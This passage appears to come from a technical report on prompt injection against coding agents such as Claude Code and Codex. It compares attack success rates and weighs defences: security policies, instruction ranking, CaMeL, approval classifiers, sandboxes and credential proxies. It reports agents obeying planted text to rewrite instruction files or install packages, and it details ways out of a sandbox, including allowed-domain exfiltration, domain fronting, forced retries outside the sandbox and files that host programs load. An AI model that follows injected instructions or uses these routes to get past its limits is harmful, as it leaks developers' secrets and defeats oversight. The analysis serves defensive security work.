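| DeepSeek Harness | *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* | 14,560 | 5.3% or 5.6%, depending on the judge |
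| Claude Opus 4.5 | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Part of 272,000 | 0.5%, the lowest of 13 models |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* | 288 | 0% |

These rates are not comparable, because both the attacks and the agents differ. At most 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this may understate the risk, because the makers of newer models have been able to study the benchmark since 2024. RedClaw-Bench probably overstates the risk, because its attacks were selected from those that had already worked in a trial run on another agent.

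The RedClaw-Bench figures for Codex and Claude Code are also based on seven and five successes, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 12% to 41% for Codex and 7% to 34% for Claude Code, so the figures don't show which product is safer.

Both agents did worse when the attacker tried to change an instruction file. Li and colleagues tested whether text in a web page or document could get an agent to copy hostile instructions into its `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Codex did so in 76.7% of 30 cases and Claude Code in 43.3%.

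Attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this means the problem is solved. They created 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to make an ordinary tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session and the attacker plants text to make the agent record health measurements.

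To find attack text that worked, the researchers ran teams of AI agents that posted notes on a shared board and could look up each other's best attempts. A database kept successful approaches for later runs. The strongest attackers succeeded against even the most resistant models. All the models resisted less as the attacking model became more capable, and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash resisted poorly. The researchers had switched off Google's usual protections around Gemini, so the Gemini results describe the model, not the finished product.

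These attacks are probably easier when the goal is harmless, because a model that has accepted an outsider's instruction may still refuse to do something plainly harmful. Such refusals offer a coding agent little protection, since installing a package looks harmless too. Claude Opus 4.5 installed Khan's package every time he tried, even though it had the lowest rate of successful attacks in the public competition, where attackers sought obviously damaging actions such as stealing data.

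### A small rate and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep an attacker with 100 attempts below a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a developer would need a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, a tenth of Claude Opus 4.5's rate in the competition.

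The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much these assumptions matter. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic reported in November 2025 that indirect injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. The attacks came from an automated tool made by Gray Swan.

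| Attempts | Measured | Predicted from 4.7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If 37% of scenarios resisted every attempt and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would be about 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Anthropic measured. Other mixtures would also fit, but if something like this is true, an attacker gains far more by moving to another target than by making more attempts on a resistant one.

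Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. One planted web page may reach hundreds of agents that run the same model, and text that works on one of them will often work on the others.

Claude Opus 5.5 had no failures in 288 tests. By the same formula, an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 288 about 5.5% of the time if the tests were independent. These tests reused 24 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 288 independent ones would. The results suggest that this model resists such attacks well, but they can't rule out a failure rate that a persistent attacker could exploit.

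### What a better system prompt can do

*SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for defending an agent through its system prompt. Its software generates a security policy of up to 10,000 characters from known attacks or an agent's past failures, and the operator adds the policy to the system prompt before the session starts. The policy takes up about 2,400 tokens, and the method requires no access to the model's weights and no second model.

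In one test, six models received harmful requests from the RedCode benchmark. Without a defence, the models carried out 67.4% of the requests that involved running harmful commands. With a policy covering every type of attack in the benchmark, they carried out 43.6%. With Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens each request, they carried out 42.7%. The rate fell to 14.5% when the operator knew the type of attack in advance and used a policy written only for that type.

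The policies caused few unnecessary refusals. With policies written from known attacks, models refused an average of at most 0.14% of 731 legitimate programming tasks on safety grounds. But the researchers didn't measure whether the agents could still complete those tasks. This matters because one model, GPT-oss, refused almost none of the harmful requests under a general policy, yet 92.5% of its attempts failed. The policy might have made the model worse at all work or only at harmful work, and the refusal rate doesn't show which.

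The general policy also allowed more harmful requests when the researchers disguised them. A version based on past failures allowed 40.1% of plain requests and 47.8% of those framed with a persona or hypothetical scenario. Nobody had tailored these disguises to the policy, so an adaptive attacker could presumably do better. All the harmful requests came from the user, so the study does not show how well such a policy works against instructions in a README or issue.

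A measure that is easy to add and prevents about a third of harmful actions is worth having for an operator who can't retrain a model. But a rate of 43.6% is far too high for an agent that holds publishing credentials.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

A model's maker can go further and train it to give some sources priority over others. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe a ranking that puts the system prompt first, the user's instructions second, and text from tools and outside content last. They conclude that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. They cite Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 blocked 88% of injections, but caution that the figure comes from the company's own benchmark.

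StruQ and MetaSecAlign also rely on training, and adaptive attacks beat both. Nasr and colleagues compare this result with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks didn't protect models from new ones. Training helped only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

*SecPO* (2026) reports that adversarial training cut attack success rates against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, by about a factor of ten and made the remaining attacks more laborious. This is a much larger improvement than the prompt changes achieved on most models.

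In one benchmark, 140 attacks still succeeded against the trained model, and in 75 of them it also completed the user's task. In one example, a project's README added an unrelated programming requirement, and the model carried it out along with the repair the user had requested. A ranking determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict, but an extra step that seems to belong to the job doesn't openly conflict with the user's request. Developers also expect an agent to follow some README instructions, such as how to run the tests, so a model that ignored them all would be much less useful.

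### Deciding the steps before reading outside text

CaMeL, a design from 2025, tries to separate control from data in the software around the model. The system plans its tool calls from the user's request before it reads anything an attacker could have written. If the user asks it to find a meeting time in an email and send it to a colleague, the plan contains one search and one message. Text in the email can affect the meeting time the system reports, but it can't add a step to the plan.

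Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. Nasr and colleagues did not test their search attack on CaMeL and similar systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such systems suit a limited range of tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful.

Coding often falls outside that range. An agent can't plan how to fix a failing test until it has read the error message, and it may then need to read a library's documentation or another file. Each of these can contain an outsider's text, and the agent has to use each to decide its next step. A fixed plan would suit narrower work, such as sorting issues or updating a known list of packages. Even there, a plan to install whatever a file lists would let an attacker supply the package name.

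David C argued for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection may never be fully removed. The test results are consistent with that, and so is CaMeL, because its guarantee comes from a boundary outside the model. The failure of 12 defences doesn't prove him right, since a better one could still exist, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have found it. Nasr and colleagues point out that experiments can show only that an attack failed to break a defence, not that the defence is robust.

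### The limits of approval

A developer can also require approval before an agent runs a command. Researchers have bypassed both human and automated review. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw that allowed such a bypass, which Microsoft patched in August 2025.

Approval has limits even when it works as intended. The person approving a command may not see the text that prompted it, and `npm install` followed by a plausible name looks the same whether it came from the developer's request or a stranger's web page. To judge the command, the person would have to look up the package, its publisher and perhaps its code. Few people will do this every time, because an agent may run hundreds of commands in one turn. On a CI runner, there is usually nobody available to approve commands.

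An automated reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can examine every command without getting tired. But it is also a model judging text, and the filter tests by Nasr and colleagues show that an attacker can search for text that gets past both the agent and its reviewer. Commands that install a package for an apparently sensible reason are especially hard to classify, because most of them are legitimate.

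Approval is more useful for rare actions with obvious consequences. A maintainer who has to confirm each release knows whether one is due, and doesn't need to work out what the agent has been reading.

### Why these defences miss invented names

All of these defences look for hostile text or limit its influence, but an invented package name involves no hostile text. Ranking instructions doesn't help, because the agent is carrying out the developer's own request and there is no conflict to resolve. CaMeL's separation doesn't help either, since the model can put the invented name in the plan before it reads anything from outside.

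A system prompt that forbids installing nonexistent packages works only if the model can tell real names from invented ones. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested couldn't tell real skill names from ones they had made up. Instructing the agent to check names when it is unsure has the same weakness, because the instruction doesn't apply when the model treats an invented name as real.

A rule in the system prompt works better if the model doesn't have to judge whether a package name is real. The rule could limit the agent to installing packages already in the project's lockfile, or require it to look up every new package and report its age and publisher. The agent might still ignore the rule, so an installer that accepts only approved packages is safer.

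## What a sandbox enforces and what it leaves open: Claude Code and Codex

The operating system enforces a sandbox from outside the model, so the same limits apply whether a command came from the developer's request, a hostile web page or an invented package name.

Claude Code and Codex both include a sandbox. Their defaults differ, and both leave an attacker some room.

### Limits instead of prompts

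Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents it as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many commands stop reading them. With a sandbox, the developer sets the limits once, and the agent asks only when it needs something outside them. In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

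That figure measures convenience. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks the sandbox stopped, or how many people or sessions the figure covers. Fewer prompts improve security only if developers read the remaining ones more carefully. In a later post, Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The high approval rate means that users rarely reject a command, but it doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless.

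### What a command can read, write and contact

In Claude Code's sandbox, a shell command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. It can read almost everything on the computer. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, that includes SSH keys and cloud credentials in the user's home folder. Developers can block access to these files, but they have to list them themselves because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

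The network limits are stricter. A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the command's behalf. When npm downloads a package, it asks the proxy to connect to the registry, and the proxy checks the registry's hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so the first request to a new domain prompts the user or, in auto mode, goes to the classifier for a decision.

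A program that ignores the proxy can't connect to anything outside, even an allowed domain. The proxy also refuses any hostname that resolves to the developer's own machine or to the address from which cloud servers obtain their credentials. Otherwise, an attacker could register an innocent-looking domain and point it at one of those addresses.

Codex starts with no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that developers can turn on the network and, separately, a proxy with a list of allowed domains. If they turn on only the network, commands can contact any address. The agent's web search tool works separately and by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This makes it harder to plant text for a particular victim, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

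The table compares the defaults in OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026 and Anthropic's more recent documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Working folder, temporary folder and added folders | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Network access | Through a proxy, with no domains allowed at first | None |
| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
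| Mechanism on Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
| Windows without its Linux subsystem | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |
| When the sandbox can't enforce the limits | Runs commands without it, unless the settings forbid this | Refuses to apply a policy it can't enforce |

The first and last rows matter most for Claude Code. The sandbox is off until a developer turns it on, and even then Claude Code can run unsandboxed if a required program is missing. A company that depends on the sandbox can configure Claude Code not to start without it.

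### How the operating system applies the limits

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny the request. A sandbox sets the kernel's rules before the command starts, so blocking an action doesn't depend on recognising the command as malicious.

On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a framework built into the operating system. The harness starts each command with a profile, a list of rules about files and connections, and the kernel checks the command's requests against those rules.

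On Linux, bubblewrap gives the command its own view of the machine. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex presents the whole disk as read-only and then makes the workspace folders writable. A command that tries to change any other file gets an error. Bubblewrap can also put the command in a separate network namespace, which has none of the machine's network connections. Claude Code uses this to ensure that the command can reach the network only through the proxy.

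Seccomp filters system calls. Claude Code's optional filter uses it to block Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. This matters because the program at the other end may have more rights than the sandboxed command. Docker, which runs containers, usually has a background service with administrator rights. A command that can reach the service's socket can have it start a container with access to the whole disk. Anthropic therefore warns that allowing this socket effectively gives a command access to the host. In that case, the Docker service would be another confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

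Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process without administrator rights restrict its own access to files and that of every process it starts. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier version of Codex that used Landlock to control files and seccomp to block the network. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default and keeps Landlock for systems where that combination doesn't work.

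With all four mechanisms, a process passes its limits on to the processes it starts. When an agent runs `npm install`, npm starts the package's install script, and the script may start further programs. All of them run under the limits the harness placed on the original command. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the limits. The sandbox therefore restricts even code that neither the developer nor the model has read.

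The limits don't apply to the harness, which started the command, or to work the harness does itself. Claude Code's tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. So do tool servers the user has connected and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. If a developer blocks the SSH folder in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't open a key there, but the agent's own file-reading tool still might. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or its separate sandbox program to put everything behind one boundary.

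### One hostile install script in four set-ups

Suppose an agent installs a malicious package, and the developer's installer still runs install scripts. The package's script tries to read an SSH key from the developer's home folder, send the key to the attacker's server, and add a line to the shell's startup file so that the attacker's code runs whenever the developer opens a terminal.

The example uses Claude Code's default file limits, which restrict writing much more than reading. The egress control allows connections only to the package registry, and nobody approves an exception.

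| Set-up | Reads the key | Sends the key | Alters the startup file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File limits only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egress control only | Yes | Not during the installation | Yes |
| Both | Yes | No | No |

If the sandbox limits only file access, the attacker has the key within seconds. The developer could block the SSH folder so that the script can't read the key, but the script could still send out the project's source code, which any command working on the project must be able to read.

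Egress control alone keeps the key on the machine while the package installs, but the next time the developer opens a terminal, the shell runs the attacker's line from the startup file. Because the developer started this shell, it runs outside the sandbox with normal network access, and the script can send the key. In its October 2025 post, Anthropic gives this as the reason a sandbox needs both kinds of limits. An agent can leak files if there are no network limits, and without file limits it can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

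When both limits are in place, the script can read the key but can't send it anywhere, and it can't use the startup file to run again outside the sandbox. It can still damage the project's files and read environment variables, which are settings a program receives from the program that started it. Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands inherit these variables by default, and developers often keep API keys in them.

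The script can also print the key along with hostile instructions for the agent, and the harness adds this output to the prompt. If the agent complies and the permission rules allow the request, it could send the key out through Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which runs outside the sandbox. Blocking read access to the key would prevent this, so it is worth doing even with egress control.

### Credentials held outside the sandbox

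A stronger measure is to keep the credential out of the agent's environment altogether. Claude Code on the web, which Anthropic released at the same time as the sandbox, runs each session on an isolated machine in the cloud. Agents there still need to fetch code from GitHub and save changes to it. Anthropic describes how a proxy lets them do this without holding the user's GitHub token:

1. The Git program inside the sandbox contacts the proxy with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose.
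2. The proxy checks the credential and the requested action, including whether the agent is pushing changes to the branch that the user configured.
3. The proxy adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

If the hostile install script ran in such a session, it would find no SSH key. GitHub wouldn't accept the limited credential, and the startup file would be on a cloud machine, not the developer's laptop. The script couldn't steal the GitHub token, but while the session lasted it could still misuse the token through the proxy for any action the proxy permits, such as pushing harmful code to the configured branch.

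Claude Code offers something similar on a developer's own computer. A developer can have it mask a credential, so that commands receive only a placeholder. When a command sends the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy replaces it with the real credential. The proxy has to decrypt the connection to do this. It doesn't do so by default, and Anthropic still describes the setting that allows it as experimental.

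If the developer doesn't specify where a masked token may go, the proxy inserts it into requests to every allowed domain. A developer can also mask only part of a file by describing what the secret looks like. If nothing in the file matches the description, Claude Code on Linux lets commands read the real file by default. On macOS, it normally blocks masked files completely, so programs that need them don't work.

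Even correct masking wouldn't make it safe to give an agent a publishing token. If the proxy adds a real npm token to requests to the npm registry, a malicious script can publish a package without reading the token. Publishing tokens should stay out of the agent's session, just as they should stay out of a build job that reads strangers' text.

Codex's cloud version installs the project's dependencies in a setup phase, with network access and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default. With that default, a malicious package that the agent chose during its work would have no access to the secrets or the network, and in most cases the agent couldn't download it at all.

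This arrangement gives less protection against packages the project already lists, because their install scripts would run while the secrets are present. Suppose an agent invents a package name and adds it to the project's dependencies. The installation fails because the agent is offline, but a developer merges the change without checking the name. The next cloud session would try to install the package during setup. If an attacker had registered the name by then, the package's install script could read the secrets and send them out. Developers can limit this risk by giving the setup phase only the secrets that the installation requires.

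### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The built-in sandboxes restrict commands on the developer's own system. A developer or company can also run the whole agent in a separate environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agents' code on isolated computers such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

These environments differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they use. A container has its own files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel. If the kernel has a serious flaw, code in the container may be able to exploit it and take over the host.

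gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself. It makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel, so code in the container has fewer flaws to exploit.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Amazon's Firecracker is a well-known program for running microVMs. Each microVM has its own complete kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate it from the host. Code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines.

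| Type | What it shares with the host | What an escape usually requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in command sandbox | Kernel, user account and most readable files | A kernel flaw, or a file or service that the rules leave open | Some tools fail |
| Container | Kernel, plus any folders and sockets the operator connects | A kernel flaw or a careless connection | Setting up and maintaining the environment |
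| gVisor | Kernel, through a much smaller set of calls | A flaw in gVisor and usually another in the host | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work |
| MicroVM | Hardware and hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor or the virtual devices | More memory and more software to manage |

A kernel flaw is probably not the main danger for a developer working on their own projects. The attacks on Cline and on the GitHub agents didn't need one, because the attackers could use permissions and credentials the operators had already given the agents. A service that runs code for thousands of customers has more reason to use gVisor or microVMs, since any customer might be hostile.

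None of these environments protects secrets that the operator puts inside it. Developers sometimes run Codex in a development container with its built-in sandbox switched off. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything available in the container, including Codex's own credentials. A malicious project could also steal a publishing token from inside a microVM with open internet access.

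Containment also matters without a prompt injection, because an agent can delete the wrong files or contact the wrong system by mistake.

### Who can change the limits

A sandbox is easiest to maintain if it denies everything at first and the developer adds what each task needs, because a list of everything dangerous will always be missing something. Claude Code and Codex both start from denial for network access and writing, but they let commands read far more than most tasks require. OpenAI's *Permissions* has an example that blocks reads across the whole disk, then allows the workspace and the system folders that common tools need. OpenAI says its own staff run Codex with a list of expected destinations and that unfamiliar domains require approval.

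The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own configuration. The attack through the Downloads folder did lasting damage because Codex could change its own settings. Claude Code's sandbox prevents shell commands from changing Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks, even when those files are in the working folder. A developer can't exempt individual files from this rule and would have to turn off file limits entirely to lift it. Codex makes its `.codex` folder read-only inside the workspace, along with `.agents` and `.git`.

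Codex also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which records each change to a project. Most Downloads folders would fall into this group. A user who followed the recommendation would have to approve any command or edit there, though text in the planted file might still persuade them to approve one.

A stranger's repository can also contain settings that loosen Claude Code's sandbox, for example by listing commands that should run outside it. Claude Code ignores these settings if an administrator requires the sandbox. Some individual restrictions hold even without this requirement, but that protection is recent. According to Anthropic, until version 2.1.285 a project's settings could allow commands to run outside the sandbox even if the user had forbidden it.

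The agent also should not be able to lift the limits itself. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can retry it outside. In manual mode the developer must approve the retry, and in auto mode a classifier decides. But if the developer has already created a rule that allows the command, the retry runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A malicious package could exploit this by deliberately causing the command to fail inside the sandbox.

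Developers can turn off these second attempts with a setting Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode. Otherwise the sandbox may depend on the same kind of classifier that adaptive attackers have learned to get past. Codex also asks for approval when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, and users can have a second agent review these requests. That agent doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so its mistakes matter only for these requests, which are the ones an attacker most wants approved.

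The operator should delete the container or virtual machine when the agent finishes, so that any altered startup file or hidden background program disappears with it. This works only if the operator also deletes anything that the next environment would load, such as a cache like the one Cline's workflows shared. OpenAI's sample development container stores its command history and Codex configuration separately so that they survive a rebuild, but a harmful change to the configuration would survive too.

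### What can still get out

In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that sandboxing keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". It now says in its documentation that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at trust boundaries and along permitted network routes.

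Any allowed domain could let data out, because the proxy checks the site's name but not whose account receives the data. An agent that can download code from GitHub can usually also send text there, and an attacker can collect it from their own account. Guan used GitHub this way to get stolen keys past the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent. Anyone can also upload files to the package registry in the install-script example, so a script that carries the attacker's own login could presumably publish the stolen key there inside a package.

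An attacker can sometimes use domain fronting to reach a site that isn't on the list. If that site shares a hosting company with an allowed one, a program can name the allowed site when it opens an encrypted connection, then request the other from inside it. Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally decrypt the connection, so it can't detect this. Anthropic suggests that users who need a stronger guarantee install their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic. That proxy can then read everything the agent sends, including passwords.

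Codex's proxy has a related weakness. Before allowing a connection, it looks up the site's IP address and blocks the connection if the address is private. An attacker who controls the domain could change the address between the check and the connection. OpenAI says the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends additional network controls where attackers may be able to change a domain's address in this way.

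Harmful code can also leave the sandbox in the agent's finished work, which other people will run. A sandbox doesn't check whether a change contains a hidden flaw. For example, an agent might add a malicious package to a project's dependencies without installing it. The sandbox would record no violation, but the package's code could run when a colleague downloads the change and runs the tests on an unprotected laptop. OpenAI tells developers to review Codex's changes as they would any other pull request. Reviewers should look up new packages before running anything, and preferably run the tests in a sandbox too.

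A file may even run without anyone accepting the change. Editors, Git and other programs on the developer's computer automatically load certain files from a project folder, so an agent that can write one of these files can affect a program outside the sandbox. In July 2026, security researchers crossed the boundaries of several coding products because programs on the host trusted files the agent had written. Some vendors released patches.

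Claude Code's list of protected files includes Git hooks, the settings of common code editors and shell startup files in the working folder. The list can cover only programs Anthropic has considered, so a build tool may load instructions from a file that isn't on it. OpenAI advises particular care with scripts, build steps and shared folders, because other people or programs may later run their contents outside the sandbox. Keeping the agent in a separate environment also helps, as long as nobody opens its project folder directly on the host.

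### Builds that fail inside the sandbox

A sandbox that blocks malicious programs also blocks some legitimate ones. Anthropic's list of known problems includes several tools that many developers use every day:

- Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox.
- Most database programs can't connect to a remote server, because they don't use the proxy.
- On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail when they check a server's security certificate.
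- Git can't use SSH connections on macOS, so developers have to switch to HTTPS.
- On Linux, a sandboxed command can't directly reach a test server running elsewhere on the same machine.

Git can also fail when switching to another version of a project if it needs to replace a protected file. The user then has to approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the command themselves.

When a tool fails inside the sandbox, the usual workaround is to exclude it, which lets it run with the developer's full access. A broad exception for even one tool can undo most of the sandbox's protection. Docker Compose, for example, starts containers according to a file in the project folder. If a developer excludes it, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then have Docker Compose carry out the instructions outside.

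If a tool fails because it needs one more folder or domain, the developer can allow only that folder or domain and leave the tool in the sandbox. For a tool that can't run in the sandbox at all, Anthropic recommends excluding only the specific command that the project needs.

A virtual machine avoids many of these conflicts, because the agent, Docker and a test database can all run inside it. It takes more work to set up, and the developer still has to decide which credentials and network connections to provide. A disposable virtual machine with a copy of one project, no personal keys and a short list of allowed domains would suit most unattended work. For a quick change on a laptop, the built-in sandbox is much easier to use, but the developer has to turn it on and block access to their keys first.
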